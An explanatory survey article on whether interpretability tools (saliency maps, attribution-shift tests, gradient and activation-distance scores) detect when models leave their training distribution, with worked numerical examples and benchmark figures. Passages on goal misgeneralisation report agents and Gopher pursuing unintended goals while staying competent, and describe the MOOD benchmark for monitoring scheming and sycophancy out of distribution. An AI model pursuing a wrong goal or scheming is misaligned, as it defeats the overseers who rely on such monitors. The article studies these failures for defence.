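# Do interpretability tools register that a model has left its training distribution?

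## What counts as leaving the training distribution, and how a warning signal is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that aims to recognise when a trained model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Detection is needed because neural networks rarely fail visibly. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a mild example, a food classifier that receives a user's selfie, and a serious one, a driving system that encounters a scene unlike any in its training and should hand control back to the driver.

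The simplest detectors of unfamiliar input use only a model's outputs. Interpretability tools examine the computation between input and output, so they might detect unfamiliar input that disturbs this computation even when the output seems normal. Testing this idea requires agreeing on what counts as unfamiliar and how to score a warning.

### Types of shift

Researchers call an input in-distribution when it resembles a model's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that detect OOD images, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if it concentrates its probability where the reference has almost none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD relative to a collection of animal pictures but not relative to a collection of vehicles.

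Yang and colleagues treat data as pairs of an input X and a label Y, and they classify shifts by which of the two changes. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the set of correct labels stays the same. Semantic shift introduces labels that were absent from training. For example, a classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. A blurred or overexposed photograph of a dog would be a covariate shift, because "dog" is still the right label. A photograph of an apple would be a semantic shift, since none of the ten labels fits it.

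Text can also undergo covariate or semantic shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, describe a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews and then given book reviews. This is a covariate shift, which they call background shift, because the words of praise stay the same while "movie" becomes "book". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is an example of semantic shift.

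Semantic shifts also vary in distance. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of an apple is a near shift, while a handwritten digit is a far one because it differs in low-level image statistics as well as content. The boundary between near and far is a convention. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, too many for Zhang and colleagues to draw the line by meaning, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" on that benchmark therefore means little more than "hard to detect", and weak results on near shifts follow partly from that definition.

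### Why language models need a reference set

Anyone can inspect the CIFAR-10 training set, but few people outside the developer can inspect the training data of a large language model. According to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), these corpora are so large that nobody can define precisely what training left out. *AP-OOD* (2026), which introduces a detection method, adds that companies keep their data private and train in several phases. "In-distribution" could then refer to the web text of the first phase or to the instructions and answers of a later one.

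Checks for whether a model has already seen a test set have had mixed success. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applied two such checks to the OPT and OLMo2 language models and in most cases could not tell whether the models had seen the supposedly new test sets. Where training data is public, researchers can measure overlap directly. *OODBench* (2026) did so for models that handle both images and text, and estimated that at least 90% of open models share no more than 5% of their content with its image set.

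A distribution shift can involve more than wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes new tools, new laws and new interaction protocols as shifts. A model may look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the interface changes, even if the text is familiar.

Researchers therefore choose a reference set to represent "ordinary" text and measure how far other text departs from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, controls the model's training completely by training it from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then add typos, one per affected word, to create a shift whose size they can set. The typos can't confuse the comparison by changing how the text is split into units, because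 the model reads one character at a time.

Another way is to restrict the data that detectors learn from. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It supplies 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples. Seven kinds of failure, including scheming and extreme sycophancy, are deliberately left out of this data, so test sets of those failures are new relative to the reference set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying language model may have seen similar material in pretraining.

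That concession applies to most work on language models. When a study reports that a signal detects OOD text, the result usually concerns the text's distance from a reference set that the researchers picked. The text may still have been familiar to the model, and outsiders can seldom test this for commercial models.

### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and wrong goals

An unusual input, a wrong output, and a model pursuing a different goal can each easily occur without the other two, but people often treat a single detector as a test for all three.

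Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish unusual inputs from wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, which overlaps with the training distribution but doesn't match it. In one illustration, they brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No step marks where the pictures become out of distribution. At the first step, a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The classifier also gets 6.3% of the original photographs wrong, and a perfect detector of unusual inputs would accept all of those.

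Similar results have been found with text. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and ran it on Yelp reviews of businesses. A language model could tell the two kinds of review apart almost perfectly, yet the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% on film reviews to 94.4% on Yelp reviews.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that runtime monitors should be designed to detect a model's errors, and that researchers should stop evaluating them on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. This is sound advice for a classifier whose outputs can be checked against known labels. It helps less with a system that acts over many steps, because each step can look competent while the whole sequence leads to the wrong result.

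*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end runs past a coin placed elsewhere. Formally, the agent earns low reward in the new environment, and a model of goal-directed agents explains its behaviour better than a model of aimless "devices" does. For this to happen, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues regard both as weak requirements that almost any real problem meets.

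*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning (training by reward). Under its definition, the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition is based on behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal internally, so an interpretability tool may have no such representation to find.

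Loss of competence looks different, and Shah and colleagues show both failures in one simulated world. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the bot, even though its observations included the mounting penalties. The agent finished with a reward far below zero, whereas idle or random behaviour would usually have earned 0 or 1.

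The remedies differ as well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce blunders, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

An input can also be novel and harmless. MOOD includes 500 well-behaved conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. A sensitive detector should flag them because they are far from the English reference set, even though nothing in them needs fixing.

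The reverse case, in which the input looks ordinary but the model misbehaves, is more troubling. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating simple expressions. Each contained exactly two unknown letters, whose values the model had to request from the user. They then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, and the model asked "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. A sum without unknowns is technically new relative to the ten examples, but it is ordinary text, and nothing in it would trigger a detector of odd wording. A detector that reads only prompts also cannot catch three of MOOD's test sets, because their prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the assistant's reply is abnormal.

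### Layers, activations and confidence scores

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The input is a list of numbers, h₀. Each layer multiplies the previous list by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a list of learned offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear function. With the common choice known as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, layer k computes

hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

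The numbers in hₖ are the activations of layer k, and most tools for examining a model's internals use them as input. The last layer of a classifier skips the ReLU and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains why it might be useful to monitor activations separately. European aviation guidance distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the internal representation. A camera frame may look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal features that the output normally depends on are missing.

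Output monitoring usually starts from the softmax function, which turns logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class for a given input. It serves as a confidence score, and a lower score makes the input more suspect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a simple baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) still rated it as highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

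Yet the score can be high on meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. This happens partly because the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67%. If all three logits triple, to 6, 3 and 0, the probability rises to 95%, although the ranking of the classes has not changed.

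Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in a single region. From there the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, so the top probability approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights and covers almost every direction. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. It does show that overconfidence comes with the architecture, because Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, built from radial basis functions, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all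 classes far from its training data.

Li and colleagues identify a deeper problem with what the score measures. Softmax probabilities express uncertainty about which known label fits, and that uncertainty can be low even when the input is from outside the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane happens to share features that distinguish the two animals. Conversely, an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects gets a low score because more than one label is correct.

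### Measuring how well a warning works

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and an operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. For a confidence-based detector, the anomaly score is the model's confidence with its sign reversed. The usual metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

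A misleading confidence score can still be useful, because AUROC depends only on ranking. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise was even more confident on real digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the two apart. AUROC is lower on harder comparisons. For an ImageNet classifier, Zhang and colleagues report 0.85 on far shifts and 0.76 on near ones. They then added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the ordinary set, because a good system should accept a blurry photo of a dog. The AUROC on near shifts fell to 0.61. Most detectors they tried lost more than ten points from this change, which means the detectors react to harmless covariate shift as well as to new content.

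FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", measures performance at one threshold, and lower is better. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ordinary inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Its successor, version 1.5, treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The choice of convention changes FPR95 but not AUROC, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

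For the first sense, Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 ImageNet models, so most OOD images were classed as in-distribution. A text model that classified sentence pairs with 96.3% accuracy did worse, failing to flag more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. A detector with an FPR95 of 26% catches 74% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, it raises 74 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.5% of its alarms are real. On a test set split evenly between ordinary and OOD inputs, about 94% would be real. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this weakness in AUROC and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

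With a stricter threshold that flagged just 1% of ordinary inputs, the detector would still raise 999 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 100 OOD inputs, only one alarm in eleven would be for an OOD input, and some of those inputs will be as harmless as the Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless anomalies to the training data so that they are no longer OOD. In the example, this would remove some of the 74 alarms on OOD inputs but none of the 4,995 false alarms.

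## Saliency maps and other input attributions

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it influenced a model's output. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Attributions might reveal problems that confidence scores miss, because a model can give a confident answer for a bad reason. If every bird in the training set appeared against a blue sky, a classifier might learn to recognise the sky. It could then be just as confident that a photograph of empty sky shows a bird, but a saliency map would show that the answer depended on the sky.

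An engineer can inspect the map for one input and judge whether it makes sense, or collect attributions for thousands of inputs and test whether their statistics have changed. Inspection has worked poorly in experiments. Statistical tests work better, though simpler tests on inputs or predictions often work as well.

### How to compute an attribution

Suppose a model multiplies its two input features, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and receives the input (2, 3). Its output is 6.

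A gradient attribution measures, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that one feature changes slightly. Here the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 2. In a neural network, backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients during training) gives the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass.

Some methods multiply each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 6 and 6 in this example. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average by how much that feature changed. Starting from (0, 0), the two features score 3 and 3. Starting from (1, 1), they score 2 and 3. The attribution therefore depends partly on the baseline the user chooses.

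Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff v(T) is how far the expected output moves from its overall average once the values of the features in a set T are known. With p features, feature j receives

Sⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out j. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

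Suppose both features in the example average 1 in the reference data and vary independently, so the average output is 1. Revealing x₁ = 2 raises the expected output to 2, and then revealing x₂ = 3 raises it to 6. In the opposite order, x₂ raises it to 3 and then x₁ raises it to 6. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ adds 2 (the mean of 1 and 3) and x₂ adds 3 (the mean of 4 and 2), and these are their Shapley values. They sum to 5, the difference between this output and the average output.

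x₁ ranks higher by gradient, but x₂ ranks higher by Shapley value. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes small changes around this input while the Shapley value describes how this input differs from the average. Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so anyone who can query a model can estimate them without access to its activations. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features have more than a million subsets, so practical software relies on approximations.

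### Looking at a single map

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps look different when a model is given images unlike its training data. They used 15 attribution methods to compute maps for images from Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One model was trained on Fashion MNIST. Three others were trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, so images like these were outside their training distributions.

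The maps from the foreign models often looked like those from the Fashion MNIST model. On a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1, the plain gradient maps scored 0.70 for the digit model and 0.57 for the ImageNet model. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels in these maps by importance, the correlation between the rankings was within 0.003 of zero for all three foreign models. For a few other methods, the rankings still agreed somewhat, with correlations up to 0.51. For most methods, a viewer would have struggled to notice that the models relied on different pixels.

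The low rank correlation isn't a practical way to detect unfamiliar data, because computing it requires a second model trained on that data. Anyone who had such a model would use it instead of the original.

Some maps also depend on only part of the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an ImageNet model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Maps from guided backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass through ReLU units, and from several related methods changed little while the upper layers were being randomized. Such maps are therefore unlikely to reveal unusual processing in those layers.

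The same paper reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. When the dogs belonged to breeds absent from training, participants declined to recommend the model, but they did so because the labels were wrong. This made the test easier, since a model can't give the right label for a breed it has never learned. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about. Wrong labels would be harder to spot in that case, and it is unclear whether the maps would help people notice the problem.

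Saliency maps did help reveal one fault, a model's reliance on image backgrounds. The experimenters pasted all the training birds onto a sky background and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest, and the resulting model classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. Its saliency maps highlighted the background even on ordinary inputs, so the warning is available before any shift breaks the link between birds and sky. Even so, participants were unsure what to do with it. Most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, but their median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some still recommended the model.

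Saliency maps may become less trustworthy just when an operator needs them. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studied classifiers of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations, holding out each location in turn. For ordinarily trained models, a measure of how faithfully the maps explain the predictions fell by an average of 24.9%, from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at held-out ones. In some examples, the model named the animal correctly while the map highlighted tree branches. These examples don't show how often a poor map accompanies a right answer, and the average drop includes many wrong answers, since these models classified only 46.1% of images from held-out locations correctly.

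Attributions can also change when the model's processing stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a classifier of handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1 and adapted a copy to pixels from −1 to 0. They adjusted the offsets in the copy's first layer to cancel the difference, so the two networks had identical activations and predictions. Raw gradients were also identical, but gradients multiplied by the input differed, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

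The product example shows why. If we subtract 1 from both features and the model adds it back before multiplying, the input (2, 3) becomes (1, 2). The output is still 6 and the gradients are still 3 and 2, but gradient times input changes from 6 and 6 to 3 and 4. A monitor that tracked this attribution would raise an alarm over a change of units. Using a black image as the baseline for integrated gradients solved the problem for a uniform shift. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a chequered pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network, the pattern appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried.

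### Testing many attributions at once

A statistical test doesn't require anyone to know what a good map looks like. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed one for tabular data, where each input is a row of features such as age and occupation. It works as follows:

1. Compute attributions, such as Shapley values, for rows from the training distribution that the model did not train on.
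2. Compute attributions for the new rows.
3. Label the old attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
4. Measure this classifier's AUROC on attributions held back from its training.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the model uses its features on the new rows much as it did on the old ones, and a higher value means that it uses them differently. Operators seldom have correct answers for the new rows, and the test doesn't need them.

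The result applies to the new batch as a whole, because the classifier can't learn what is distinctive about the new attributions from a single input. Rare anomalies also barely raise the AUROC. If the classifier could perfectly separate a share s of the new batch and the rest were ordinary, the AUROC would be 0.5 + s/2. With 100 unusual inputs among 100,000, it would be 0.5005, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance.

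In the journal version, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) examined when attributions reveal a shift that other tests miss. In one experiment, a model learned to predict the product of two independent features, each with mean zero. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution as before, but the two had a correlation of 0.2. A standard test on each feature separately detected no shift, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 on samples of 50,000. The same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

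The difference arises because each feature's Shapley value is half the product x₁x₂ when both features average zero and are independent in the reference data. The product averages 0 for independent features and 0.2 for these correlated ones, so the average attribution moves from 0 to 0.1. But the model's predictions move too, because they estimate the same product. In a similar experiment that gradually increased the correlation between the features, the attribution test's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.97 for a test on predictions.

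Tests on predictions miss a shift when its effects cancel out. Suppose a model adds x₁, which ranges from 0 to 1, to x₂, which ranges from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the sums keep the same distribution, but x₁ contributes more than before and x₂ less. Attributions reveal the swap, but so does a check of either feature's range. In both examples, an operator who ran simple tests on both inputs and predictions would have caught the shift.

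Attributions have a clearer advantage over input tests when the data change in ways the model ignores. A feature with no effect on the output has a Shapley value of zero, whatever its distribution. When Mougan and colleagues shifted an irrelevant third feature by 1, the input test flagged the change but the attributions stayed the same. Monitoring attributions instead of inputs would therefore avoid some alarms about harmless changes, although a test on predictions would avoid those alarms too.

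On real data, the attribution test did about as well as the simplest alternative, a feature-by-feature test of the inputs. The researchers trained an income model on census records of White Americans, then added a growing share of records from another ethnic group. The attribution test's score had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, compared with 0.99 for the input test. Correlation doesn't measure how much a score rises, so even a linear increase from 0.500 to 0.501 would give a correlation of 1. In a similar experiment with 42 combinations of model and detector, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63.

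The attribution test is more useful for diagnosis. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to other places in 2018, of which Puerto Rico differed most. Place of birth contributed most to the difference when the model predicted income, while citizenship status contributed most when it predicted whether someone's commute exceeded 20 minutes. A test on the inputs alone can't make this distinction, because it ignores the model.

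No test of this kind can detect concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers change, as happened with shopping habits during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model given the same inputs produces the same attributions, however wrong its predictions have become. Mougan and colleagues also leave open whether the method works for images or text.

Published tests of attributions as shift detectors from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and some papers that sound relevant address other problems. *TriGuard* (2025) defines an "attribution drift score" as the distance between two integrated-gradients maps of the same image, one computed from a black baseline and the other from a blurred baseline. In the product example, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) gave attributions of (3, 3) and (2, 3), so the drift was 1 although the data had not changed. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection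 for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that gradient maps are often noisy and brittle under shift. It uses the size of gradients at each layer to make explanations more stable, rather than using the explanations to detect shift.

A case study in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) is a closer match. It attributes the model's output to internal components instead of pixels. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, so that a picture lies near text describing it. One version of CLIP represents an image as a sum of contributions, each from a neuron in the last convolutional layer acting through one attention head, a unit that weights different regions of the image. Each contribution lies in the shared space, so the researchers could look for the ones closest to a given word.

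One test used photographs from the Stanford Cars dataset, grouped by year. For a concept such as "yellow", it measured how much the five neuron-head pairs that best matched the word contributed relative to the whole output. These contributions correlated with the true presence of the concept at 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible", averaged over the years where the calculation applied.

This approach describes in words how a dataset has shifted, and it needs only one forward pass per image. However, someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and Bu and Gandelsman did not set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms. The study also tracks changes in a dataset's contents, and such a change does not necessarily take the model outside its training distribution. CLIP, for example, was trained on a vast collection of web images that very likely included many yellow cars.

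### Scores built from the size of a gradient

Gradients can also produce a score for a single input. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm takes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its input. It measures how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then computes the gradient of that divergence for every weight in the last layer and adds up the absolute values. Inputs from the training distribution should get a higher total, since the model usually gives one class a high probability for them.

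For the weight connecting activation hₖ to class j, the gradient is (pⱼ − 1/C)hₖ, where C is the number of classes. The total therefore splits into two factors:

GradNorm = (Σₖ |hₖ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|).

The score is the total size of the activations entering the last layer multiplied by a kind of confidence score, and computing it doesn't require backpropagation. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence factor is 0.66, so activations totalling 10 would give a score of 6.6.

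Combining the two factors improved detection. On an ImageNet model tested with four sets of images from other categories, GradNorm missed 54.7% of the OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. The maximum softmax probability missed 77.0%, and the best output-based score that Huang and colleagues tried missed 71.0%. With a different network, GradNorm's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the best output-based score, 0.881 against 0.873. Using gradients from all the network's layers worked less well than using the last layer alone, missing 69.4%.

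The meaning of a large gradient depends on which quantity is differentiated. When Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform target with the model's own predicted class, the pattern reversed, and ordinary inputs had smaller gradients than out-of-distribution ones. The gradients of the two groups also overlapped much more.

*GAIA* (2023) is closer to attribution. It computes the gradients of each class score with respect to the network's internal feature maps, then combines abnormalities in those gradients into one score per image. One version's average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 across four experimental settings.

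Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input can make a ReLU network overconfident. Scaling also enlarges the activations, so both of GradNorm's factors increase, and GradNorm scores the input as more ordinary the further it moves from the training data.

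## Distance from past activations

A distance score measures how far a new input's activations lie from those recorded on a reference set. It avoids GradNorm's problem with scaled-up inputs because the distance grows with the activations.

On images, distance scores are among the best detectors, but they miss about a third of unusual pictures on a large benchmark. On text, their results range from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

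### Mahalanobis distance

The most common distance score works as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference set and store the activations of one layer, a list of numbers z for each input.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how pairs of activations vary together.
3. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].
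4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of held-back reference inputs stay below.

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to how much the activations usually vary in that direction. Suppose a layer has two activations that average zero and vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) scores 1, because a deviation of 10 is typical for the first activation. The point (0, 4) scores 4, although it is closer to the mean in raw units. Many papers omit the square root and report 1 and 16, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

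The covariance also captures unusual combinations of activations. If two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) scores 2.1 but (2, −2) scores 8.9. Neither value is unusual alone, but the two activations almost never have opposite signs at that size.

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) describes a simpler detector. It records a normal range for each neuron, for example from its 1st to its 99th percentile on clean data, and counts how many neurons fall outside their ranges on a new input. It ignores combinations, so (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both get a count of zero. The method still did well on images very unlike the training data. With an ImageNet transformer, its AUROC was 0.99 for optical illusions involving animals and 0.96 for astronomical images. A separate autoencoder, trained to reproduce ImageNet pictures, had an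 AUROC of only 0.19 on the astronomical images, which means it usually rated them as more normal than ImageNet photographs.

A single mean is a poor summary when the reference activations form separate clusters. If half of them lie near −5 and half near 5, with a mean of 0, an input whose activation is 0 gets a distance of zero although no reference activation is near it. For classifiers, the usual remedy is to compute a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix, then score an input by its distance to the nearest class mean.

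### Nearest-neighbour distance

Even with class means, the Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) statistically tested this assumption on a classifier's activations, and every class failed. Their alternative keeps all the reference activations, scales each vector to length 1, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Without the scaling step, which makes no sense for a single number, this score would correctly flag an input at 0 in the two-cluster example.

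On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of out-of-distribution images on average and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Results varied widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis distance did better on photographs of house numbers, missing 9% against 28% for nearest neighbours, but worse on photographs of scenes, missing 84% against 48%.

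How well the nearest-neighbour score works also depends on how the network was trained. When Sun and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which pulls activations from the same class together, the score missed only 11% of unusual inputs. The activations of ordinary inputs were more compact, which left more empty space where an unusual input would stand out.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near shifts, such as a new class that resembles the known ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed a correction that also fits one "background" Gaussian to the whole reference set, ignoring class. The relative score subtracts the squared distance to the background from the squared distance to the nearest class:

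relative score = min over classes c of [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)] − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole reference set.

Suppose one activation tracks an animal's shape and another tracks brightness, and both have a variance of 1 within every class. Over the whole reference set, shape has a variance of 100 because the classes differ in shape, while brightness still has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the class nearest to both inputs below lies at the overall mean. An input with that class's average shape but a brightness 4 units from the mean is at a squared distance of 16 from both the class and the background, so its relative score is 0. An input with average brightness but a shape 4 units from the class mean is at a squared distance of 16 from the class and 16/100 from the background, so its relative score is 15.84.

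The relative score therefore discards unusual features unrelated to class. This helps to detect an unfamiliar species, but the plain distance is better for warning an operator about strange lighting.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) show in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* that, apart from constants, the score measures how much more likely the activations are under the background Gaussian than under the best-fitting class. When classes are large and well separated, the score closely tracks the odds that an input belongs to a new cluster, under a statistical model that always allows for unseen clusters. They also found that the covariance matrices of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ by more than chance would explain, so the shared covariance matrix is only an approximation.

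### Normalising the activations

The same distance score can work much better on one network than on another. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD images whose creators removed any that belonged to ImageNet classes. The Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of the OOD images with a SwinV2 transformer and 31.3% with an older vision transformer, although the older model was the less accurate classifier.

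They traced the difference to the length of the activation vector, ‖z‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the SwinV2 model, the length varied much more within and between classes than it would if the activations were Gaussian. Inputs with short vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were ordinary, and many OOD images had short vectors. Plain black or single-colour images often cause this problem because they barely activate the network. For 10 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the SwinV2 detector missed at least 10% of the images.

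The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every activation vector by its length before computing means, covariance and distances. For example, (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The change reduced the SwinV2 model's miss rate on NINCO to 31.3%, and the detector no longer failed any of the synthetic tests.

Normalisation makes the scaled-up input harder to detect. Once the input's activations grow in proportion to the multiplier, their direction becomes nearly constant, so the normalised distance stops growing. It will then detect the input only if that direction is unusual.

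*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested the same scores on 12 transformers trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of OOD images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones, averaged over the same five image sets. The results for 44 models come from Müller and Hein.

| Score | 44 ImageNet models | 12 transformers |
|---|---|---|
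| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 36.0% |

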